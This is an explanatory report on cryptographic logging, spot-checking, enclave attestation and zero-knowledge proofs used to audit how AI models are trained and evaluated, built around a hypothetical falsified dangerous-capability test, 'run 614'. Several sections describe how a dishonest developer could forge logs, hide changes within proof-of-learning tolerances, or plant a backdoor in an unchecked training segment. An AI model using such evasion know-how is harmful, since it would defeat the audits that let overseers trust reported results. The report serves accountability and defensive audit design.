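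Suppose a developer trains a model for 60 days, runs its 1,000 evaluations over the next week and then releases it.

### What to commit, and by when

The developer should commit to each record before having a reason to alter or replace it. The table gives the latest useful time to commit to each one.

| Record | What to hash | Commit no later than |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Each document, with its source and any filtering decision | Before the training program loads it |
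| Code | The exact version, with the software image and drivers it runs on | Before training starts |
| Configuration and seeds | Every setting, and the numbers that start the random generators | Before training starts |
| Checkpoints | Each file, with its training step | As soon as the program writes the file |
| Evaluation plan | The tests, number of attempts, grader, pass mark and checkpoint | Before the first run |
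| Transcripts | Prompts, outputs, settings and the reason the run ended | When the run ends, before anyone reads it |
| Scores | The score, the grader's version and the transcript's hash | When the grader finishes |
| Sign-off | The decision, the approver's name and the tree head they relied on | Before the release |

Each entry also contains the hashes of the entries it depends on. The score for run 614 points to its transcript, the transcript to the checkpoint, and the checkpoint to the configuration, code and data. If the developer tested one checkpoint and released another, the hashes won't match. *Training Witnesses* (2026), a protocol for certifying how a model was trained, has a similar structure. It starts with a root record and a measurement record, followed by a signed hash chain of the training steps.

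The entry for the training data can be the head of a separate Merkle tree. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a paper on tampering in audio datasets, builds such a tree. The hash for each recording covers its identifier, its label, the sound file and the features computed from it, so changing a single label changes the tree head. The training program checks the head before loading any data, and stops if the head doesn't match.

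In that design, every stage signs its output before the next stage uses it. This catches an intruder who swaps files between stages, but not a dishonest developer, who can swap the files and sign again. Before training begins, witnesses should therefore countersign a tree head that covers the data.

Engineers change settings during a long training run, so the developer can't settle everything in advance. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking how a model was trained, points out that a record-keeping system cannot require a fixed procedure, because finding a good one is part of the work. The log can accommodate changes if the developer enters each one before it takes effect.

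However, the developer should fix the evaluation plan before testing begins. Otherwise, it could run each test ten times and report the best result, or lower the pass mark after seeing the scores. The sign-off should cite a tree head for a similar reason. If the board approves the release on the basis of a particular tree head, nobody can later claim that the board had seen a report logged a week after the approval.

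The developer also has to specify which bytes to hash. In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) commit to the parameters of a small model after rounding them to eight decimal places, so that tiny numerical differences don't change the hash. But two models that differ only beyond the eighth decimal place would share a commitment. For a large model, it is safer to hash the file as stored. Their tree also repeats the last hash on any level with an odd number of hashes, so a list of three records has the same tree head as the same list with its third record repeated at the end. The tree rules in RFC 9162 avoid this.

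### Who holds the keys

If one team could sign the records, run the log and countersign its tree heads, it could rebuild the whole history after run 614. A developer could divide the work like this:

1. The evaluation machines sign the transcripts and scores. The security team controls their keys, and the people who run the tests have no access to them.
2. Each person who approves a release signs with their own key.
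3. An outside company runs the log and signs its tree heads. It receives only hashes, so it never sees the attack code from run 614.
4. Witnesses from several organizations countersign the tree heads. The auditor could be one, and a rival developer or a university could be another.

The developer keeps the files, preferably in locked storage, and gives the auditor a copy of each tree head. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026), a design for logging the tools that language models use, calculates that the chance of undetected tampering is negligible. But this holds only if someone preserves the tree heads and exports them from the system. *Training Witnesses* separates the roles further. It treats both the trainer and the verifier's own host program as untrusted, and relies on a small attestation engine separate from both.

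Keys for human sign-offs need particular care, because anyone who steals one could approve a release. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) propose using Sigstore, the software-signing project that runs the Rekor log. An engineer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft, and her computer creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore issues a certificate, typically valid for only ten minutes, that ties the public key to her identity. She signs the file's hash and submits the signature to Rekor. She can then delete the private key so that nobody can steal it later.

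This moves the trust to the identity provider. If the developer's own login system is the identity provider, an administrator could log in as the head of evaluations and approve the release in her name. She would find the false entry only if she searched the log for her own signatures. Google is both an AI developer and an identity provider, so its sign-offs would be more convincing if another company confirmed its employees' identities.

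### What a million records a day would cost

A developer might reach a million records a day if it logged every step that AI agents take in long tests. With SHA-256, a million hashes take up 32 MB, and storing the whole tree roughly doubles that. The tree head is 32 bytes, and an inclusion proof needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. After a year at this rate, the log would hold 365 million hashes, about 12 GB, and the longest inclusion proof would have 29 hashes.

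A million transcripts averaging 100 kilobytes each would take up 100 GB, about 3,000 times as much space as their hashes.

Creating the entries is also quick. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) describes a design that produces a record of the same size for every event, for uses such as clinical trials. Each record has a fixed number of fields, usually 8 to 12, each a hash of one aspect of the event, such as its inputs, its outputs or the model version. A signature covers all the fields. Kao's prototype took 28.4 microseconds per event on a single thread, so a million events would take less than half a minute. On 16 cores, it produced 280,000 records a second. A million records and their signatures need a few gigabytes of disk space.

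Those tests used artificial events with random contents, and a real system would need more time to hash long transcripts. The prototype also uses an elliptic-curve signature, and post-quantum signatures are much bigger, often several kilobytes each. To save space, the developer could sign only the tree heads and the few records that need a person's signature.

Sending tree heads outside the company adds a separate cost. Kao suggests sending them after every event for high-stakes decisions and in batches for routine ones. Batching cuts this cost by a factor of 10 to 100. Evaluations for dangerous capabilities belong in the high-stakes group, while the routine output of a training run could wait for an hourly tree head.

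### Hashing a multi-terabyte checkpoint

Checkpoints are the largest files in the log. Meiklejohn and colleagues measured how long it takes to hash them on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory. Their software cuts a large file into 1 GB pieces, hashes each piece and then hashes the list of hashes.

| File | Size | Time to hash |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-7b | 48 GB | 1.7 seconds |
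| Test file | 1 TB | 13 minutes |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.3 TB | 32 minutes |

Saving the 1 TB file took 69 minutes, and hashing it added 19% to that time. Signing a model and logging the signature took about half a second more, regardless of the model's size.

The times rise sharply once a file no longer fits in the server's memory, because the server then has to read it from disk. During training, many machines each hold a piece of the model in memory. If each machine hashed its own piece before writing it to disk, the developer could avoid most of the delay.

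Even without that improvement, hashing would take very little computing time compared with training. Suppose the training run uses 10,000 AI chips for 60 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours, and saves a 10 TB checkpoint every hour. (Checkpoints used to resume training contain more than the finished model, so they can be several times larger.) At the speed measured for the 1 TB file, one server needs 2 hours and 13 minutes per checkpoint, so three servers could keep up. Hashing all 1,440 checkpoints would take 3,200 server-hours, or one for every 4,500 chip-hours of training.

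Keeping all the checkpoints would take much more storage, 14.4 petabytes in total. *SciCheck* reduces this by using a single tree head to commit to all the checkpoints from one pass through the training data, then keeping only the segments the verifier selects for checking. As with an auditor's sample of evaluations, the developer must commit before it learns which segments will be checked. The developer of a large language model may train it on most of the data only once, so it could use one tree head per day of training instead.

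### Recording how the training data was used

A Merkle tree of the training data can help settle copyright disputes. Suppose a novelist asks whether her book was in the training data. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe a tree in which a secret key determines each document's position. The developer proves that it computed the book's position correctly, then shows either that the book is there or that the position is empty, without revealing anything about the other documents.

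In the researchers' test, existing software for such trees took 96 seconds to commit to 100 million entries and only tens of microseconds to create or check a proof. The test could not go further because the software kept everything in memory, but the researchers expect disk storage to allow billions of entries. The proofs refer only to the list the developer committed to, so they would not reveal whether the developer also trained on other data. If it did, the list would have been incomplete from the start rather than tampered with.

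FG-Trac, which Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, introduce, records what happens to each item of training data. It keeps five logs:

- the link between each person and a pseudonym;
- whether the item served for training, validation or testing;
- which kinds of input the model gave most weight to, such as brain scans or a patient's age;
- how much the item pushed the model toward or away from particular predictions;
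- the time, cost and model version of each training event.

FG-Trac regularly combines the logs in a Merkle tree and puts the tree head on a blockchain, while the logs stay private. A patient with permission to query the system can find out when the developer used her data and check the answer against the blockchain. Chen and colleagues tested FG-Trac on a standard set of small images and two sets of brain scans.

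| Dataset | Items | Epoch time without FG-Trac | Epoch time with FG-Trac | Size of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 60,000 | 9.31 s | 9.47 s | 1.2 GB |
| ABIDE brain scans | 871 | 0.53 s | 1.31 s | 1.1 GB |
| ADHD-200 brain scans | 582 | 0.28 s | 0.83 s | 0.48 GB |

Logging slowed training on the images by less than 2%, but training on the brain scans took 2.5 and 2.9 times as long. Chen and colleagues attribute the longer times to logging every batch and storing the data needed to calculate each item's influence. Logging barely changed the models' accuracy or prediction time.

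The influence scores would be the main obstacle for a frontier model because they require a separate calculation for every training item at every selected checkpoint, which is roughly like going through all the training data again each time. A frontier developer would probably leave them out. Recording only the times when the program used each item takes much less computation. The image test produced about 200 bytes of logs per image per pass. At that rate, one pass through 10 billion documents would produce about 2 TB.

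Often the developer doesn't need to record the contents of each batch separately. If the seed, the code and the list of documents fully determine the order in which the program reads the data, committing to those three also fixes the order. An auditor with access to them can work out which documents were in any batch.

FG-Trac assumes that the developer runs the logging software as designed. Chen and colleagues say it does not address operators who bypass or suppress logging before the commitment. A developer would hide run 614 this way.

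### What developers publish today

Some companies already sign the models they release. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced a free signing tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) in April 2025. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) presented a standard format for the signatures. One signature covers a list of hashes for all of a model's files, including its weights, configuration and any datasets. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has adopted the format too.

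Voluntary signing can also go largely unused. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lets publishers sign their uploads with their own keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of its models are signed this way.

A signature on a released model does not show how the developer trained or tested it. NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, after all the decisions that an auditor would want to examine. The OpenSSF format has room for extra information, and Maruseac and colleagues plan to add details such as training data sources and hardware. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes an earlier prototype that used security chips to link a model's weights to the data and code behind them. The prototype worked only for fine-tuning, which is additional training of an existing model, and no third party had audited it.

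At least one frontier developer publishes a list of commitments, though for a different kind of record. Anthropic (2026) uses its models to find security flaws in other people's software. It can't describe a flaw publicly before someone has had time to fix it, so it first publishes a hash of the details. On November 2, 2026, the list contained 7,349 hashes. As each case progresses, the company adds the status and severity, and finally the name of the affected project. If it withdraws a commitment, the hash stays on the list.

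The same method would suit run 614, whose transcript contains attack code that the developer can't publish. But the ledger would need better evidence of when each hash was created. Anthropic says the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash. The company also publishes a checksum with each dated version of the page, but an outsider needs an old copy to notice if an entry has changed or disappeared. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a public mailing list, quotes the page's total of 1,596 disclosed flaws as of May 22. Someone would have to copy the hashes somewhere public in the same way, or Anthropic could timestamp them.

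People do read the ledger. The security company VulnCheck noticed that it wasn't updated for its first three weeks, and that some fixes seemed to predate Anthropic's reports of the flaws. An evaluation log would benefit from similar scrutiny.

Logging in real AI development remains largely untested. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of methods for making AI systems accountable in practice, including audit logs. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic conditions.

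### What the hashes and tree heads reveal

Even a log that contains only hashes can leak information, because an inclusion proof contains the hash of a neighboring record. In a log of just the 1,000 runs, the proof for run 613 includes the hash of run 614. Anyone who receives the proof could guess a record as short as "run 614: fail" and check the guess against the hash.

The random number that the developer adds before hashing, known as a salt, prevents this. Every record needs its own salt. If records shared one, opening a single record to an auditor would let the auditor guess the contents of the others. A million 32-byte salts a day would take up another 32 MB.

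A developer can easily overlook personal identifiers in its logs. FG-Trac creates pseudonyms by hashing each user's ID, and Chen and colleagues' description includes no salt. If the IDs have nine digits, an ordinary graphics card can try all billion possibilities in seconds. The pseudonyms don't appear on the blockchain, but anyone who obtained the private logs could probably identify the people in them.

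A record's length can also give away its contents. Kao notes that in a medical log, a large record may indicate a scan or a long clinical note. In an evaluation log, an unusually long transcript may indicate that the model completed an attack. Fixed-size records solve this problem in the log itself, but a storage company could still see the size of each encrypted file. The developer can pad the files to a few standard sizes.

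The developer will find it harder to hide how many tests it runs and when. Each tree head contains the size of the log, so a competitor might notice 400 extra entries shortly before a release and guess that something had gone wrong. The developer could send every tree head to its auditor and witnesses in confidence, and publish only one a week. It could also add dummy entries so that the log grows at a steady rate. If the entries are salted, nobody can tell the hashes of dummy entries from those of real ones.

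However, dummy entries give the developer a new way to hide a real run. It could log run 614 and later tell the auditor that the entry was a dummy. The developer should therefore have to open every dummy entry to the auditor, who can check that it contains only an agreed word such as "padding".

### Erasing a record without breaking the log

Data-protection law may require a developer to delete some of its records, because training data and transcripts of tests that use real conversations may include personal details. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, with exceptions such as data that a company needs for a legal claim.

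Because the log is append-only, the developer should keep personal data out of it from the start and enter only a salted hash. The rest of the procedure relies on encryption:

1. The developer encrypts each file with its own key and stores the key separately.
2. The log receives a hash of the original file and its salt.
3. To erase the file, the developer destroys its key and salt.
4. A new log entry records who did this, when and for what reason.

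Destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including backups and copies in write-once storage that nobody can delete. If the record is short or predictable, the developer also has to destroy the salt, because anyone who had it could guess the contents and check each guess against the hash. The developer can't calculate all its salts from one master secret, since it could then recreate any salt it claimed to have destroyed.

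The method works only if nobody kept another copy of the key or the unencrypted file, and the log can't prove that. Whether a regulator accepts an unreadable copy as erased is a separate legal question, and the answer might change if someone later finds a way to break the encryption.

Hashing the original file is more complicated than hashing only the encrypted file, but it prevents a developer from using one encrypted file to show two different results. With some common encryption methods, a person can prepare an encrypted file that opens with two different keys to give two different texts. A developer could keep one key that shows run 614 as a fail and another that shows it as a pass.

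After the erasure, the hash still proves that the developer committed to something at that position, but an auditor can no longer learn whether run 614 passed or failed. If the missing file was a training document, nobody can repeat the training run exactly. The developer also can no longer use hash-tree renewal, which requires the original file.

A dishonest developer could destroy the key to run 614 and claim that somebody had asked for erasure. That claim should rarely be plausible for safety tests, because staff or contractors usually write the prompts and few transcripts need to contain personal data. To guard against this, developers could leave a copy of each key with an independent archive, which would destroy it only after seeing the erasure request.

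Salts for evaluation records need the same protection. Suppose an employee saved a copy of the transcript of run 614 before the developer erased it. Without the salt, nobody can check that copy against the hash in the log. If the auditor has held the salt since the day of the run, a match would prove that the copy is genuine.

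## How can an outsider tell whether a logged result is true?

A matching hash shows that a transcript is the one the developer logged, but not that the model wrote it. Suppose an employee types a refusal for run 614 and logs it as a pass. The hash, the timestamp and the witnesses' signatures will all be valid. An outsider has to compare the entry with the computation it describes to expose the lie. They can repeat part of the computation, have it run on hardware that signs a statement of what code it ran, or demand a mathematical proof that the computation happened.

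### Repeating part of a training run

Proof-of-learning, a method from 2021, checks training by repeating small parts of it:

1. The developer saves regular checkpoints during training and records which data it used between them.
2. The verifier picks some of the stretches between two checkpoints.
3. For each stretch, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

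The method deters forgers only if faking the checkpoints takes as much work as training honestly. *SciCheck* cites later research in which forgers built logs that passed with less work. This is possible partly because the verifier can't demand an exact match, since computers round numbers. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and gets 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so honest runs on two machines give slightly different results, and the differences can build up from step to step.

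Two complete training runs that start from different random parameters end with different models, and both can be valid. The verifier therefore starts from the developer's own checkpoint, repeats a short stretch of training and accepts any result that is close enough to the logged one. A forger can hide changes within that tolerance.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a forger could hide. In its scenario, a customer pays a provider to fine-tune a model, and the provider adds a small push toward a wrong answer on 100 chosen examples, as strong as the check allows. The table shows how often the attack changed the model's answer and still passed the check. The middle columns use a check in the style of proof-of-learning, which measures one overall distance between the verifier's parameters and the provider's.

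| Steps between checkpoints | Qwen3-4B (language), one distance | BERT-large (language), one distance | ResNet-152 (images), one distance | All three models, OVIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% | 0% |

A single distance combines millions of differences, so a large change to a few parameters can go unnoticed among tiny changes to the rest. The tolerance also has to grow with the number of steps, which lets a forger make larger changes without being detected.

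OVIG instead compares gradients, the corrections that training computes for each parameter. Before the job starts, someone runs honest training on several kinds of chip and records how much the gradients differ, from the smallest differences to the largest. The provider's work must then stay within a limit at every point of that range. These limits cut the attack's effect on the Qwen model by a factor of more than 100,000. OVIG also caught every cruder shortcut that Su and colleagues tried, such as skipping a tenth of each batch of data. It wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps in the main tests, and 1.1% when the limits came from a different dataset.

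Testing the finished model would not have been enough to detect the attack. In another experiment, the attack changed an image model's answers on all ten targets but lowered overall accuracy only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

The zeros in the last column are encouraging, but OVIG's designers chose the attacks, and researchers found the weaknesses of proof-of-learning only in later work. OVIG also needs a committee with an honest majority, and the committee sees the training data.

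### How many checks are enough?

Suppose a fraction f of a run's segments is false and the verifier checks k of them at random. Each check misses the false segments with probability 1 − f, so all k miss with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the segments are false, a verifier who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. The same chance requires 29 checks if 10% are false and about 3,000 if 0.1% are false. The number of checks needed barely depends on the length of the run, which makes random checks attractive for long runs.

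*SciCheck* tested the formula on small models with up to 500,000 parameters. A cheater trained honestly for part of a run, then faked the rest by repeatedly submitting the last genuine checkpoint. The verifier reran ten segments of 50 steps each.

| Share of run faked | Formula: at most this share passes | Share that passed in tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

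Most of the excess over the formula came from unlucky draws. But one cheater escaped detection even though the verifier had drawn a partly false segment. The cheater had stopped training after 35 of its 50 steps, and the tolerance was loose enough for the result to pass.

The framework also compares statistics from every training step with those of a run that the verifier trains independently. This catches some kinds of tampering without any checkpoints. For example, if a cheater reverses the sign of a random share s of the corrections, a measure of how consistently they point one way falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its normal value, so reversing 30% of them reduces it to about 16%. But a cheater can copy the statistics of genuine training, and no statistical detector in the tests did much better than chance against that. Most of the detection came from the repeated segments, which took less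 than 1.5 seconds per submission. The verifier's own run takes most of the computation and brings the total to between 1.5 and 2.3 times that of training the model again, so an auditor of a frontier model would have to do without it.

It is not enough for the developer to commit before the draw. Random checks also depend on two other rules:

- The developer must commit to the checkpoints before the verifier draws the segments. If the verifier announces a fixed number of draws bit by bit during training, the developer will know when the last one has happened and can cheat safely from then on. Giving each segment the same independent chance of a check avoids this.
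- Each segment must start where the previous one ended, and the last must end at the submitted model. Otherwise, the developer could present checkpoints from one run and a model from another. OVIG enforces this, while *SciCheck* leaves it to a future version.

### What spot checks would cost at frontier scale

The earlier example, a 60-day training run on 10,000 chips with a checkpoint every hour, has 1,440 one-hour segments, so repeating 300 of them would use about a fifth of the original run's computing power. With a checkpoint every minute, 300 segments would take only five hours, but the developer would have to write 10 TB to disk every minute.

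Even 300 checks would probably miss a single falsified segment, which might be all a developer needs to plant a backdoor (a hidden behavior triggered by a particular input). The chance of checking that segment is 300 in 1,440, or 21%. With minute-long segments, it falls to 0.35%.

Su and colleagues make up for a low chance of detection with a deposit that the provider loses if the committee catches it cheating. In their example, checking 5% of the work adds 14.3% to the computing cost and requires a deposit of about $493. But by their formula, the deposit has to be about 21 times the cheater's potential gain if there is a 5% chance of detection and a 0.5% chance of wrongly rejecting honest work. A release on schedule might be worth billions of dollars to a frontier developer, so a large enough deposit is hard to imagine.

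### Repeating an evaluation

Repeating an evaluation takes much less computation than repeating training. An auditor who has the checkpoint, the prompt and the settings for run 614 can run the prompt again. Language models usually choose each word at random from several likely ones, so the log should also contain the seed that determined those choices. The evaluation plan should fix the seed in advance, so that the developer can't try several seeds and log only the one that produced a refusal.

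Rerunning a model with the same seed may give a very different answer, because a rounding difference can change a close choice between two words and so affect everything after it. The auditor can instead feed the logged answer back into the model and check at each point whether the model would have chosen the next word. Rounding can explain an occasional mismatch on a close choice, but a refusal that an employee wrote would probably produce many clear mismatches.

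An auditor who repeats all 1,000 runs this way can find the false entry without relying on luck. But few outsiders have a copy of a frontier model or the chips to run it. If the auditor sends the prompts to the developer's servers, the developer can recognize the prompt for run 614 and return the refusal again.

### Hardware that signs what it ran

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a hardware-isolated part of a computer that can sign a statement of what code it is running. This lets the auditor use a machine that the developer or a cloud company owns. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it works:

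1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control.
3. The auditor sends a nonce, as in a timestamp request, and the chip signs it together with the hashes. The signed statement is called an attestation.
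4. The auditor compares the hashes with those of the software they expect, and only then sends the test prompts.

The enclave encrypts its memory, so the computer's owner can't read the prompts or the model's answers.

The auditor still has to trust the chip maker. If the secrets leak, or the chip maker mishandles the keys behind its certificates, someone could sign false attestations. The lowest layers of software are also closed, so outsiders can't inspect them. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every customer, so the operator can't alter them to target one victim. In their view, the chip maker and the company that runs the machine would have to collude to fake the evidence.

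The auditor also has to trust the code, because an attestation shows which program ran but not whether it works correctly. If the scoring software contains a line that turns every fail into a pass, the chip will still sign its hash. Someone therefore has to review the source code, and anyone should be able to rebuild the program from it and get the same hash. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that an audit found 28 issues in a system that uses enclaves to process private messages, including eight severe flaws that could have let attackers get around its privacy protections.

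### The Attestable Audits prototype

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype for safety tests, described in *Attestable Audits*. The auditor and the developer each send encrypted files to an enclave, which runs the test and releases only the overall result. The enclave also signs the result together with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and publishes the attestation in a transparency log. If run 614 had been done this way, an employee who replaced the answer with a refusal would not have had a valid attestation for the refusal.

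The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which at the time used ordinary processors instead of AI chips. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model that they had to compress to fit in memory, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The last column shows the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Set-up | Words or word parts per second | Cost per 100,000 | MMLU score |
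|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model in the enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Compressed model, same number of cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Uncompressed model on an AI chip, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%. Most of the total slowdown came from using ordinary processors, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on AI chips to have much lower overhead.

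In this prototype, Amazon both made the security hardware and ran the cloud, so it could fake an attestation without another company's help. Running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers would let readers choose which manufacturer to trust. But a flaw in any one of those enclaves could expose the model and the test questions.

### The double-blind test of a Gemini model

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. As Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, normally either the evaluator gives the developer its test questions, which could end up in later training, or the developer gives the evaluator its model. The double-blind evaluation was meant to solve this problem.

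The research institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI used unpublished prompts from the benchmark organization MLCommons on topics such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had ever processed these prompts. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts to look for content that would be harmful in Singapore. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that manages each side's files and runs code only after both sides approve it.

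The test ran in Google's cloud on a machine with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 chip, both with enclave features. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. A trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had used only public material: the old model GPT-2 and five test questions.

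The chips attested to the software on the machine, but Trask and colleagues, who include staff from Google and the other participants, describe several gaps:

- AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code for running the model. The plan was to let Google hide parts of its code as long as those parts called only approved functions that can't send data out. But Gemini relies on proprietary components, and replacing them would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
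- Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system and get the same hash, because the build process needs private signing keys. Its source code is open, and Google publishes the expected values.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Google therefore owned the model, operated the machine and took part in the verification. That may be acceptable when the aim is to prevent test questions from getting into training data through accident or carelessness. It would not be enough for an AAL-4 audit, in which the auditors assume that the company may be lying. AVERI's staff also scored the answers themselves, so the scores depend on their judgment and not on the attestation.

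Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5% and say that legal agreements and code review took more effort. But they ran the test on one chip with 80 GB of memory, and the largest models need many chips working together. They plan to extend the method to such clusters next.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For run 614, the developer could prove that the model behind a published commitment produces the logged answer when given that run's prompt. The auditor would check the proof with a short calculation, without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. The developer could not produce a valid proof for the typed-up refusal.

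These proofs are still too slow for frontier models. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, cites one system that took about an hour to prove an answer from an 81-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and a faster one that needs up to 15 minutes for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving one pass for each of the developer's 1,000 runs could take more than ten days, and frontier models are many times larger. The paper also cites an earlier estimate that put the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times the training itself.

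Existing systems also convert the model to exact arithmetic first, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this acceptable for checking answers but not for training, where the aim is to prove that the chips carried out a particular series of operations.

A proposal published in June 2026 is for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The developer commits in advance to the model's design, its starting weights and its data. During training, it publishes Merkle tree heads of intermediate results, while an outside device records traffic between the machines. An auditor can then challenge any step. The developer repeats that step on its own chips and proves that a random sample of the numbers is consistent with its commitments and the chips' rounding rules.

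The proof is practical because it covers only a sample of the numbers. By the formula above, 4,605 random checks have about a 1 in 10^20 chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the numbers. But if the developer changed only one number in a million, those checks would have less than a 0.5% chance of finding the change.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order, so that repeating a step gives exactly the same result. That would remove the need for a tolerance, which a forger could use to hide a forgery. They also estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029.

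The estimate depends on solving 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the part of training that computes corrections to a model with at least a million parameters, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say nobody has done. If this is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. Existing methods of fixing the order of additions would also cut communication speed by 64–89% for one common way of splitting a model across chips. The proposal doesn't yet cover two increasingly important parts of frontier AI: models that use only some of their parameters for each word, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A developer could therefore prove its pre-training and still hide what it did to the model afterwards.

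### Is the tested model the one people use?

A log entry can be true but describe a different checkpoint from the one released. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that Anthropic's report on Claude 4 describes running the same evaluations on many checkpoints during training and using the results to guide it. An entry that says only "Claude 4: pass" would be of little use because it doesn't identify the checkpoint. nostalgebraist also objects that if a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes, the released checkpoint is bound to pass, so the result is weaker evidence of whether the model is safe. A log that listed every checkpoint with its result would at least show how many failed first.

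An outsider can compare the hash of the tested checkpoint with that of the released one, but a match shows only that the files are identical. The same weights can behave differently with other standing instructions, safety filters, tools or randomness settings. If run 614 took place without filters and the public version has them, the hashes will match even though users may never see the attack code. The reverse is more worrying, because a developer could test the model with strict filters and later loosen them without changing the weights.

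Different files can also behave almost identically. Saving the same weights in another format changes the hash, and so does retraining the model to be dangerous. An outsider can't tell from the two hashes which of these happened. Companies often release a compressed version of a model because it is cheaper to run, so a mismatch can be innocent. Schnabl and colleagues suggest doing the compression inside an enclave, which would sign a statement linking the two hashes. The statement would prove where the compressed model came from, but that model may still behave differently from the original. In their tests, the compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU, partly because of other differences in the set-up.

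People who use a model over the internet can't hash it, because the weights stay on the company's servers. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the public version in an enclave too. The enclave looks up the audit in the transparency log, hashes the model and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the audit. It then signs every answer together with the model's hash, the user's prompt and the audit result. A user who received attack code from a model that had passed its audit could take the signed answer to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

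In *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (2026), Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, objects that outsiders can't confirm that the system in a published safety assessment is the one they are using, or that the transcript is complete. The "Model 4.5" people use today may not be the one they get tomorrow. By comparison, makers of proprietary operating systems often give each component a hash so customers can tell whether two copies are the same.

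Tang would start by including a hash in the name of every released snapshot and making the snapshot's answers repeatable. This takes little effort and would help users detect silent changes. A user could save a prompt and its answer, then send the prompt again a month later with the same settings. A different answer under the same name would mean that something had changed.

This check would be weaker against a dishonest developer, which could publish the hash of the tested model and run another one. To detect this by repeating answers, an auditor needs a copy of the tested model, or access to it in an enclave, and must compare its answers with those of the public service. Repeatable answers are also harder to provide on a busy server, because grouping users' requests differently can change the order in which numbers are added, which can change the answers. If the hash covers only the weights,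 the developer can still loosen the filters, so it should also cover the standing instructions, filters and settings, much as an operating system's list covers every component.

Tang also wants an immutable record of the tests behind each published assessment. Write-once storage or a transparency log can provide that today. But the auditor would still need to repeat run 614, or see an attestation for it, to rule out the possibility that a person typed the refusal instead of the model producing it.

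## Why can a log not prove that nothing was left out?

An auditor can expose a false result from run 614 by repeating the run or checking its attestation, but first the auditor has to know that the run took place. If the developer never logged it, there is no entry to check.

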